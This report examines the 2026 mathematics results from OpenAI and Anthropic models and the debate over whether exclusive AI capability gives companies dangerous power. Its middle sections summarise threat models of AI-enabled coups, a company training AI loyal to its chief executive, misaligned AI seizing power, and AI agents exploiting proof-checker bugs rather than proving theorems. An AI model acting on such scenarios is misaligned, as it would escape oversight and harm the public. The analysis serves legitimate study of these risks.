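# Concentration of AI Capability in a Few Frontier Labs: The Case of Advanced Mathematics

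## The labs, their models and the mathematics of 2026

In 2026 AI models solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including some of the most famous in either field. Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, built the models behind nearly all of the best-known results, and only company staff could use several of those models at the time. Some mathematicians and AI researchers argue that this gives a company a kind of power no company has had before. Others doubt that skill at mathematics amounts to power. To judge the argument, a reader needs to know how companies build and release AI models and what it takes to be sure a proof is right.

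### From training to release

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. In 2026, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three have reported advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math*, but the Google work it mentions is older. In that work, Google's systems reached medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

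To train a model, a lab starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The lab adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well. It then trains the network further on tasks where a person or a program can score the answer. Mathematics suits this further training because a program can often check whether an answer is right.

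A lab has a working model as soon as training ends, and often sooner, because it can try out intermediate versions. Staff can start using the model immediately, but customers have to wait while the lab tests it for dangerous abilities, builds safeguards against misuse and reduces the cost of running it for millions of people. At this stage it is an internal model, available only within the company that trained it.

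In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published proofs by its model GPT-6 Astra before releasing the model to the public. On 1 August it published solutions to ten old problems and credited them to an internal version of Astra, its "next major model", as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Axios's article on Astra's public release also mentions a result Anthropic published on 10 August, so outsiders had Astra's proofs for more than a week, and possibly much longer, before they could use the model.

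OpenAI did the same on a larger scale in October. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributed many new results to an "internal frontier model" and said the company was working to release that model responsibly. Safety is a real reason for delay, but a lab may also wait to keep an edge over its rivals, and outsiders have little way to tell these motives apart. The capability lead is the distance between what a lab's best model can do and what anyone outside can do, measured in results or in months. It tends to renew itself because the lab is usually training a model's successor by the time that model reaches the public.

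A closed, or proprietary, model is one whose weights the company keeps private, so others can use it only on the company's terms, if at all. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and, with the right hardware, run. Selective access means a company lets chosen people or organisations use a model it has not released, or has released only with restrictions.

In the autumn of 2026, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence had selective access to an internal model from Anthropic's Claude family. Running its own software on the model, the start-up proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a 2009 claim about the limits of quantum computers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), who posed the problem with Andris Ambainis, wrote that he did not know how much credit belonged to the start-up's software and how much to the model. He had known of the proof for several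 weeks and had to keep it secret.

### Proofs that a computer can check

An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has answered. Many open problems are conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved. A proof derives a statement from axioms and earlier theorems by logic alone. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs on paper often have gaps and small mistakes, and that they rely on background knowledge readers share with the author. Readers also accept these proofs partly because they trust the author. This informal approach works poorly when an AI model writes hundreds of papers at once.

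Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. Mathematicians most often write these proofs in a language called Lean, according to Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*, largely because its library, Mathlib, already contains so much mathematics.

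In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules. As *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains, if the kernel accepts the whole proof, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter how anyone found the proof. The author's reputation and motives therefore have no bearing on whether the proof is valid, even if the author is a company with shares to sell.

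That leaves two things to trust, the kernel and the statement. Kernels can have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a series that came to light in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. The usual precaution is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

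Checking the statement is harder than checking the proof, because a kernel cannot check whether the statement says what its users meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who runs the blog, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless version that ranges over Lean's natural numbers is false, because they include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it, so the error would come to light. An error that makes the statement true but far easier than the real problem is worse, because it can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

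A human expert in Lean can typically compare the statement with the problem quickly, but the comparison can also be laborious. Buzzard cites a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Checking a proof can also require powerful hardware. In September an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) recorded. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the 13 million lines of code, but his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company gave him temporary use of a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone with such a machine could have done the same, but few mathematicians have one.

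### The main results

The results that set off the debate came within little more than six months.

| Date (2026) | Result | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | OpenAI |
| 1 August | Ten older problems in mathematics and computer science | OpenAI, with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results | OpenAI, with an internal model |
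| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude |
| 24 November | Strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming | OpenAI |

The unit distance conjecture concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for any ε above zero once n is large enough. OpenAI's model disproved this, which means that for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the first time a large language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*,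 observed that the model drew on some highly non-trivial mathematics by humans, though he thought no human should get credit for the solution.

The Navier–Stokes problem is more famous. It asks whether a smooth flow can break down under the equations that describe how fluids move. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each in 2000. OpenAI's answer, which Hales lists as "forced blowup", is that a flow under a suitable outside force can break down in finite time. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the company had formalized the whole result in Lean. OpenAI then got into a dispute over credit with Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on a rival proof.

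The October 6 release, the largest by number, included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient method can improve on the approximations already known, unless a whole class of hard problems turns out to be easy. According to the count on Xena, about 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without it because of a sign error. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that had Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of those papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

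OpenAI published three more results on 26 October, including the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The linear programming result followed on 24 November. Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity under many linear constraints, as an airline does when it schedules crews. OpenAI's algorithm is "strongly polynomial", meaning that it is efficient and that its number of arithmetic steps depends on the number of variables and constraints, not on how long the numbers are. The researcher Sophie Huiberts had ranked finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

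The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It holds that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line in the complex plane with real part ½. If so, the count of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Alpöge, a number theorist on Anthropic's technical staff, announced on 20 November that he had found a proof while working with Claude, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). He released it as 17 million lines of Lean.

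Which version of Claude Alpöge used is less clear, because ABC News, Quanta Magazine and Maier all write only "Claude". An internal model is plausible, since Anthropic had one working on related questions by the summer. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased research version had raised the proven share of zeros on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. But that does not settle which model Alpöge used in the autumn. This matters because, if a publicly available model was enough, the scarce resources were his expertise and his computing budget. Quanta Magazine judged that Alpöge's result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model.

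Verifying the proof took about a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) logged the checks as they finished; one independent checker verified the full proof in under 28 minutes. He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, but the checkers came from other people.

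De Toffoli and Duede object that something no human can follow is not a proof in the sense that matters, because a proof should be intelligible and give insight. Two days after the announcement, according to Maier, nobody could explain the argument from end to end, not even Alpöge, and a prose draft had run past 250,000 pages. The theorem can be true even if nobody understands its proof, and outsiders could verify it for themselves. But the publication at first gave them very little they could use to produce the next result.

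### Concentration and power

In this debate, concentration means that a few companies have a capability that nobody else can match and that others can use only with those companies' permission. Concentration is a matter of degree, and it is much higher when one company leads by two years than when three rivals share a lead of three weeks.

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes that others cannot prevent. A lab could have it through money or through knowledge, for example if it learned before anyone else that a widely used encryption method can be broken. It could also have power by controlling which researchers get a tool their field has come to need. The most extreme form is force, which a lab could have if the same capability were used to build weapons or attack computer networks. But a lab can have the capability without power, because proving a theorem about prime numbers does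 not by itself compel anyone to do anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the Riemann proof should alarm people. According to Williams, Yudkowsky likened it to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Most power stations use uranium enriched to 3 to 5% and bombs typically use about 90%, but most of the effort of enrichment goes into the early stages. The comparison therefore suggests a company that has no weapon yet but has already done much of the work towards one. Williams leaves open the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with a task such as planning a wedding. The two views lead to very different answers about whether sole possession of such a capability gives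 a company power that others should fear.

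## The argument that an exclusive AI capability gives a company dangerous power

Yudkowsky's comparison with enriched uranium is a short version of a longer argument. Several people have made different versions of that argument about AI companies in general, often without mentioning mathematics. The argument rests on four premises.

1. One or two companies have an AI capability that nobody else has.
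2. Their lead lasts or grows.
3. They can turn the capability into knowledge, money or force that others cannot match.
4. Nobody outside the companies can stop them from using it.

The conclusion is that these companies have dangerous power.

A company with unmatched force that nobody can stop has power almost by definition. The premises about the lead explain how a company could get into that position and why it might stay there. This power would be dangerous even if nobody at the company were malicious, because people outside could not correct a bad decision or an honest mistake.

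The argument requires all four premises to be true. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the probability that all four are true would be about 41%. They are not independent, however, because a fast-growing lead makes it easier for a company to outmatch everyone else and leaves a government less time to step in.

### How a lead of a few months could become dangerous

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, gives a full version of the argument as it applies to companies. She starts by arguing that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. This is already happening in software, where AI systems find so many weaknesses that developers rely on AI to find and patch them fast enough. In her more speculative examples, auditors may need AI to catch fraud that other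 AI systems commit at great speed, and police may need drones to stop assassins who use drones. She expects that every country's military would eventually depend on AI to defend it against other countries' AI.

That dependence does not give any single company much power as long as several sell AI of similar quality. In June 2026, Cotra thought they did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been within a few months of one another for a couple of years, and she considered ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable.

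Cotra thinks this could change once AI does AI research about as well as people do. Each generation of models would then help to build the next, and progress could become much faster. She sees a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months at that point would quickly develop AI far more powerful than any competitor's. Other companies' systems would no longer be an adequate defence against it. She writes that people might have to rely on Claude itself for protection against Claude.

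A company in that position could train its AI to be loyal to the company's values or its chief executive, then sell it to the government. Cotra compares the result to a government run by foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best model internal and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. OpenAI has already kept a model internal while using it for mathematics, though publishing proofs is very different from building weapons.

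Cotra says repeatedly that the danger depends on "takeoff speed", meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff is slow, rivals have time to catch up and governments to react. She does not give a numerical estimate of the danger.

Cotra argues that even an AI that does exactly what its makers want could make them too powerful. She also worries about misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, but this argument does not depend on it. To keep companies from gaining too much power, she is interested in requiring them to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would have to check that they complied.

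### How AI research could widen the lead

One step in Cotra's argument is that a small lead in time can become a large lead in ability. Suppose a single number could measure a model's ability, that this number doubles every twelve months at every lab, and that one lab is three months ahead. Its model is then about 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If AI researchers speed up the work at every lab until ability doubles every month, and the leader is still three months ahead, its model is eight times as capable.

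The number of months by which the leading lab is ahead could also grow. If the lab keeps its best model internal, only it can use the model for research, so it gets more done each month than its rivals. Several things limit this growth. Copying a method is easier than discovering it, employees take ideas with them when they change jobs, and large experiments need chips that better code cannot replace.

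The speedup from AI depends on how much of the research it can do without help. If AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, could do half of a lab's research instantly, people would still have to do the other half, so research would go only twice as fast. For it to go ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90% of the work. A lab could therefore automate half its research and still be well short of the feedback loop Cotra describes.

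This is only a rough guide. The gain could be smaller because someone has to check the agents' results, or larger because agents may do useful work that nobody would otherwise have time for.

Cotra's proposed rule would force companies to sell every model they use internally, but outsiders might still get less help from those models than the labs do. A lab pays only the computing costs of running its own models, while a university has to pay the list price and may not be able to afford to use them as heavily.

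### Why a company alone may be less dangerous than a company with a president

In 2025, before Cotra wrote her essay, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, published a report on how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025) summarise the report in *AI-enabled coups*. They describe the danger in three steps: humanity develops superhuman AI, a small group controls it, and the AI seizes power for that group. They adapted this from the usual account of an AI takeover, in which a misaligned AI seizes power for itself. They consider the two dangers comparable in importance but think people have paid far less attention to coups.

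The report is mainly about seizing power over a single country. But Davidson and colleagues suggest that a person who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country leads in superhuman AI. The small group could be government officials, company executives or both, so the report does not single out companies.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a more recent essay written for Forethought's newsletter, tries to work out which of these groups is the most dangerous. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8%. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two routes that contribute the most are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government teaming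 up with a leading AI company.

These estimates assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. A reader who gives those two conditions together a 50% chance would halve the estimates, from 23% to about 12% overall and to about 4% for a company leader alone. The author describes the numbers as a combination of gut feelings and a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and the ranges around them are wide. So the ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages.

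These estimates also come from a small circle of people. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* names only three organisations that do much of the work on the subject: Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI. Its author is connected with EuroSafeAI and wants more people to join the field. The argument may still be right, but few people outside that circle have tried to quantify it.

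The essay rates a company leader acting alone as less dangerous because the company would have to get past its own government. nonplus thinks the government could see the company becoming too powerful and would have the means to stop it. This directly challenges the premise that nobody outside the company can intervene. A company needs electricity, buildings and staff, all of which the courts and the police can reach.

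Cotra's scenario shows how that protection could fail. A government might not see the danger in time if the company keeps its best model internal. It might also lose the means to act if its own military depends on the company's AI. So the disagreement is largely about whether the government would notice the problem while it could still act. A fast takeoff would give it less time to do so.

If the head of government is the company's partner, the main obstacle disappears, because the person who could order the police to step in does not want to. The company supplies the AI, and the partner supplies legal authority and command of the armed forces. AI could also remove limits on the partner's own power. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that earlier expansions of presidential power still met human limits, and that AI removes them. Officials get tired, can handle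 only so much work and sometimes refuse orders. AI systems that carry out every order would not have these limits.

In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader named Linch wrote that a government is much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partially or fully, than to be overpowered by one. The White House could then influence which models a company releases and what goals it gives them. Linch saw this as a danger in its own right.

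Another Forethought piece, *AGI and World Government*, gives more weight to the danger from companies. It tentatively favours a government-led project to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities. It argues that nobody designed company boards to control political power, and nobody has tested whether they can. An AGI built by a private company would by default serve either the company's chief executive or its governance structure. Even in the second case, the chief executive might outwit the board or strike a deal with it.

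The two pieces are compatible but hard to act on together. Putting a government in charge deals with the weakness of company boards, but it gives the head of government more of the power that makes that office dangerous. The choice between company and government control depends on how well courts and legislatures can restrain the head of government, which varies from country to country.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a podcast interview in August 2026 that he worried a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. He also fears that AI could escape human control, but he thinks this fear could itself lead to concentrated control, because frightened people may be willing to give up a lot of liberty for safety.

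Altman accepts that concentration is dangerous but differs from Cotra on what causes it. Cotra wants outsiders to check what companies do with their models, while Altman worries that too much caution will put control in too few hands. Wheatley took Altman's remarks as a veiled reference to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants governments to regulate AI more strictly. Altman has a commercial interest in avoiding such regulation. His company had also published ten mathematical results from an unreleased model three weeks earlier, and its most powerful models are closed, although it released two open-weight models in 2025. It still matters that the head of a frontier lab concedes the danger, because doing so does not help him sell AI.

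### The version mathematicians make

Mathematicians tend to write about who controls their field, and few mention coups. Marco Gualtieri comes closest to the full argument in *Mathematics and the LLM* (2026), a letter to the Notices of the American Mathematical Society. He writes that the current "AI cartel" seems to want "the privatization of all scientific inquiry". He expects the companies to sell research back to scientists as a service funded by subscriptions and advertising.

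Gualtieri also explains that the companies would want mathematics in particular because it helps people build powerful systems that they can control. His examples include cryptography, weapons, financial arbitrage and the algorithms behind AI itself. This is a version of the premise that a company can turn its capability into money or force. But it is a claim about mathematics as a whole, and many of the theorems that AI proved in 2026 have no known use of this kind. Still, Gualtieri thinks large language models could open an era of expansion for mathematics if mathematicians can deal with the problems the models cause.

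"Cartel" is a strong word, since it usually means companies that cooperate to avoid competing. OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard, and in September they were on opposite sides of the dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes problem. But competing companies can still leave everyone else dependent on them, and that dependence seems closer to what Gualtieri objects to.

The most prominent group to criticise the labs' use of closed models is the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an external advisory board. According to AGMAI, they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead. The members are unpaid and can give advice, but they have no say in any company's decisions.

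On 29 September, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked the labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that most scientists cannot use. The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) welcomed the statement. In his summary, the labs' activity places a heavy burden on the mathematical community, and the labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models.

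A week later, OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts. AGMAI had also asked labs to release any significant results they already had as soon as possible, so the publication did not in itself show that OpenAI had ignored the group. But more results followed in late October and November, which suggests that the labs did not stop testing. This is some evidence, within mathematics, for the premise that outsiders cannot stop a lab. However, AGMAI could only try to persuade the labs, so its failure is weak evidence about what a government could do.

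AGMAI was mainly concerned that people understand the proofs, and its members want mathematicians rather than companies to direct that work. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reports on a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, that refers to a "severe misalignment" between the tech industry and their field. Both statements describe a conflict between what companies want and what mathematics needs. Neither claims that a company could overpower a state, so signing does not imply support for Cotra's argument.

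### What happens if the labs stay level

People can investigate now whether one company has a capability that others lack, but they can only forecast whether its lead will last. They can partly investigate whether the company could turn its capability into money or force, because that depends on what its models can do outside mathematics. Law and politics, as well as technology, determine whether anyone could stop the company.

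If the leading labs stay level with one another, most of Cotra's argument fails. A government that distrusted Claude could use ChatGPT or Gemini to defend itself, and a company that developed a new weapon would face rivals able to develop defences. Cotra considers trying to keep several companies at the same level. But she thinks this would be hard to arrange, and a close race leaves each company less time to make its models safe.

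The mathematicians' complaint would still apply if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exactly equal and all a year ahead of every university. No single company could dictate terms to the other two, but a mathematician without access would be no better off than if only one company existed. So when someone says that others cannot match a lab, it matters who the others are. For Cotra, the others that matter most are rival labs and governments, while for Gualtieri they are scientists and the institutions they work in.

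It can be hard to tell whether a capability is exclusive. In July 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when an algebraic transformation can be reversed. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, stressed that Alpöge works at a private company and has access to its most advanced models and tools. But Anthropic sells Fable, so, as with the Riemann proof, the model itself may not have been what set him apart from other mathematicians.

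People could also lose influence without any one company getting far ahead. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. That reason weakens as AI replaces people in more and more roles. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to keep its citizens productive and content. This can happen without anyone planning it or seizing power. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, who worked on the coup report, also drew attention to such gradual changes in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025.

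This account challenges the four premises in one respect: if Kulveit and colleagues are right, keeping the labs equally capable would not be enough, because competition is part of what pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI. But it also supplements them, because gradual replacement could make a sudden grab for power easier by reducing the number of people whose cooperation a company or a president would need.

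### What "unprecedented" would have to mean

Cotra warns in her subtitle that the leading AI company could gain "unprecedented power". Testing that claim requires knowing what kind of power she means and whose power to compare it with. She seems to be comparing it with the power of other companies, because she objects to private companies having the power of nation states. A company could gain unprecedented power in this sense without becoming as strong as the United States.

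No company earns as much as 1% of the world's gross domestic product (GDP), and no country earns more than a quarter, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. These figures provide a baseline for financial power. The other kinds of power are harder to measure, but we can still say what would count as dangerous.

| Kind of power | What would set an AI company apart from today's companies |
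|---|---|
| Money | It earns more than 1% of world GDP |
| Force | It has weapons that a major military cannot defend against |
| Knowledge | It keeps making discoveries that outsiders cannot match for years |
| Control of access | A whole field of research cannot continue without its permission |

These thresholds compare an AI company only with today's companies. Some companies in earlier centuries had their own armies, so a comparison with all companies in history would need higher thresholds.

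*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets a much higher threshold. A single actor or small group must have enough power to severely disempower most people, and the arrangement must have become entrenched and self-reinforcing. Nothing OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026 comes close. The definition is useful for describing what people fear, but it works poorly as a warning, because by the time anyone could confirm that a company had met it, it would probably be too late to do much about it.

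An early warning has to rely on things people can observe sooner. They can track how many months separate the leading labs and whether that gap grows as AI does more of the research. They can also check whether a government knows what internal models exist and whether companies obey its orders to stop using one. In mathematics, they can measure how long it takes someone outside a lab, using only public tools, to prove what the lab's internal model has proved.

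## How far the labs' internal models are ahead, and how many labs have them

OpenAI announced the public release of GPT-6 Astra, the model behind its August proofs, on 3 September 2026 (Willison, 2026). By then, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company already had an internal model that was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". It had been training this model since 28 August and began testing it on all the open Millennium Prize Problems on 1 September.

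The internal model was still in training while it worked on the problems, and OpenAI switched to a more fully trained version partway through. Four days is too little time to train a frontier model from scratch, so OpenAI probably started from an existing one. If so, a short period of extra training was enough to put the internal model well ahead of OpenAI's own product.

### What the results cost

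OpenAI's ten August solutions were cheap to produce. The company priced them using the public rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and gave a figure of about $2,000. SiliconANGLE (2026) and The Decoder both report this as the total for all ten, or about $200 each, while Willison took it to be the cost of each solution. Neither reading includes failed attempts, because OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried.

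The Navier–Stokes proof in September took far more computing. OpenAI gave different groups of AI agents different versions of the question, so that some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others that they can break down. Staff also gave the agents some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler problem for about 50 hours and showed that a flow can break down even without an outside force.

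After that success, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff used Codex, the company's programming agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas for further prompts. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version.

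OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. An estimate based on token counts is similar. Labs charge customers by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion for Navier–Stokes. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at the same price. OpenAI's own costs may be quite different because it ran another model on its own computers.

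In October, OpenAI spent much less on each problem and tried many more of them. It gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the most powerful setting of OpenAI's chatbot. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result, but stress that the estimate is rough. By their figures, the Navier–Stokes proof used as many tokens as 6,500 to 130,000 average October results.

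### The success rate in October

If each group of results counts as one problem, 372 out of 4,000 is a success rate of 9.3%. But OpenAI classed 63% of the groups as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, according to Leech and colleagues. They also found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

The cost of the whole campaign depends on what the failures cost. If each failure cost as much as a success, $100 to $1,000, the 4,000 attempts would cost $400,000 to $4 million in total. The table shows that total divided by the number of successes, under three definitions of success.

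| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems | Estimated cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any published group of results | 372 | 9.3% | $1,100 to $11,000 |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% | $1,700 to $17,000 |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% | $2,600 to $26,000 |

The assumption about failures could be wrong in either direction, because a model may stop early on a problem it can't solve or keep going until it reaches its limit. The estimates also leave out the cost of training the model and the wages of the people who prepared the papers.

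At least one important result probably took much more computing than the average. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that the zeta function's non-trivial zeros all have a real part of exactly ½. Before October, mathematicians knew only that the real parts lie in the strip between 0 and 1, excluding a thin sliver near each edge. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, that none has a real part below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. OpenAI says that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours of computing.

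The number of successes may still fall. The sign error that made OpenAI withdraw three manuscripts was found within a day, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 proofs, repairs that Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. The withdrawals and repairs together affect about 2% of the manuscripts, but few people could have read many of the papers in four days.

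Errors can also spread, because some of the papers depend on others. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", in a note quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). The Lean proofs are a safer basis for judging the model, and even a 4% success rate on open research problems is extraordinary.

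### Whether money or access is the barrier

For most of the October problems, the barrier was access to the model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it got most of the results by giving one prompt to one agent. An outsider with the same model would not have needed to manage thousands of agents for those problems.

Many mathematicians could also have afforded the computing for a single problem. OpenAI's newest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $40 per million output tokens (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), so 1 to 20 million tokens cost between $40 and $800. But an outsider who pays this gets the public model, which may not be good enough to solve the problem.

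Money matters more to someone who wants to try thousands of problems. Few mathematics departments could spend between $400,000 and $4 million on attempts that mostly fail, but a government or a wealthy foundation could. Repeating the Navier–Stokes effort would cost about $5.2 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's price. It would also require people who know how to guide 10,000 agents and software to coordinate them.

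Experts can sometimes make up for a weaker model with time and skill. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge needed only a public model for his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, also worked on fluid equations for almost a year. They mainly used Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Willison, and made their breakthrough on 15 August. They proved that an Euler flow can break down when an outside force acts on it. OpenAI's agents needed about 50 hours for the version without a force. The results differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much time the newer model saves.

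### How long outsiders wait for an internal model

OpenAI published Astra's proofs 33 days before it announced the model's public release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that only a limited set of organisations got the model on the first day, and that other paying customers got it a few days later. OpenAI also had the model for an unknown time before it published the proofs, so the full delay was longer.

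The wait for the autumn model is harder to measure. The description of the model in OpenAI's October announcement links to the Navier–Stokes page, so the two sets of results probably came from the same model or successive versions of it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 70 days after it published the Navier–Stokes proof. If GPT-6.2 Astra is a version of the autumn model, outsiders waited about ten weeks. If it is a weaker model, they were still waiting in early December, almost three months after the proof.

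OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents Astra as a model for professional work. Its section headings cover web design, coding and cybersecurity but not mathematics. OpenAI may have made the public version cheaper to run at the expense of its ability to do research mathematics, but the launch page is not enough to establish this.

| Internal model | Result and date of publication | Possible public release | Wait |
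|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal version of Astra | Ten older problems, 1 August | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 33 days |
| OpenAI's autumn model | Navier–Stokes problem, 8 September | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 70 days if it is the same model |
| Anthropic's research version of Claude | Share of zeta zeros on the line, 10 August | Unclear | Unclear |

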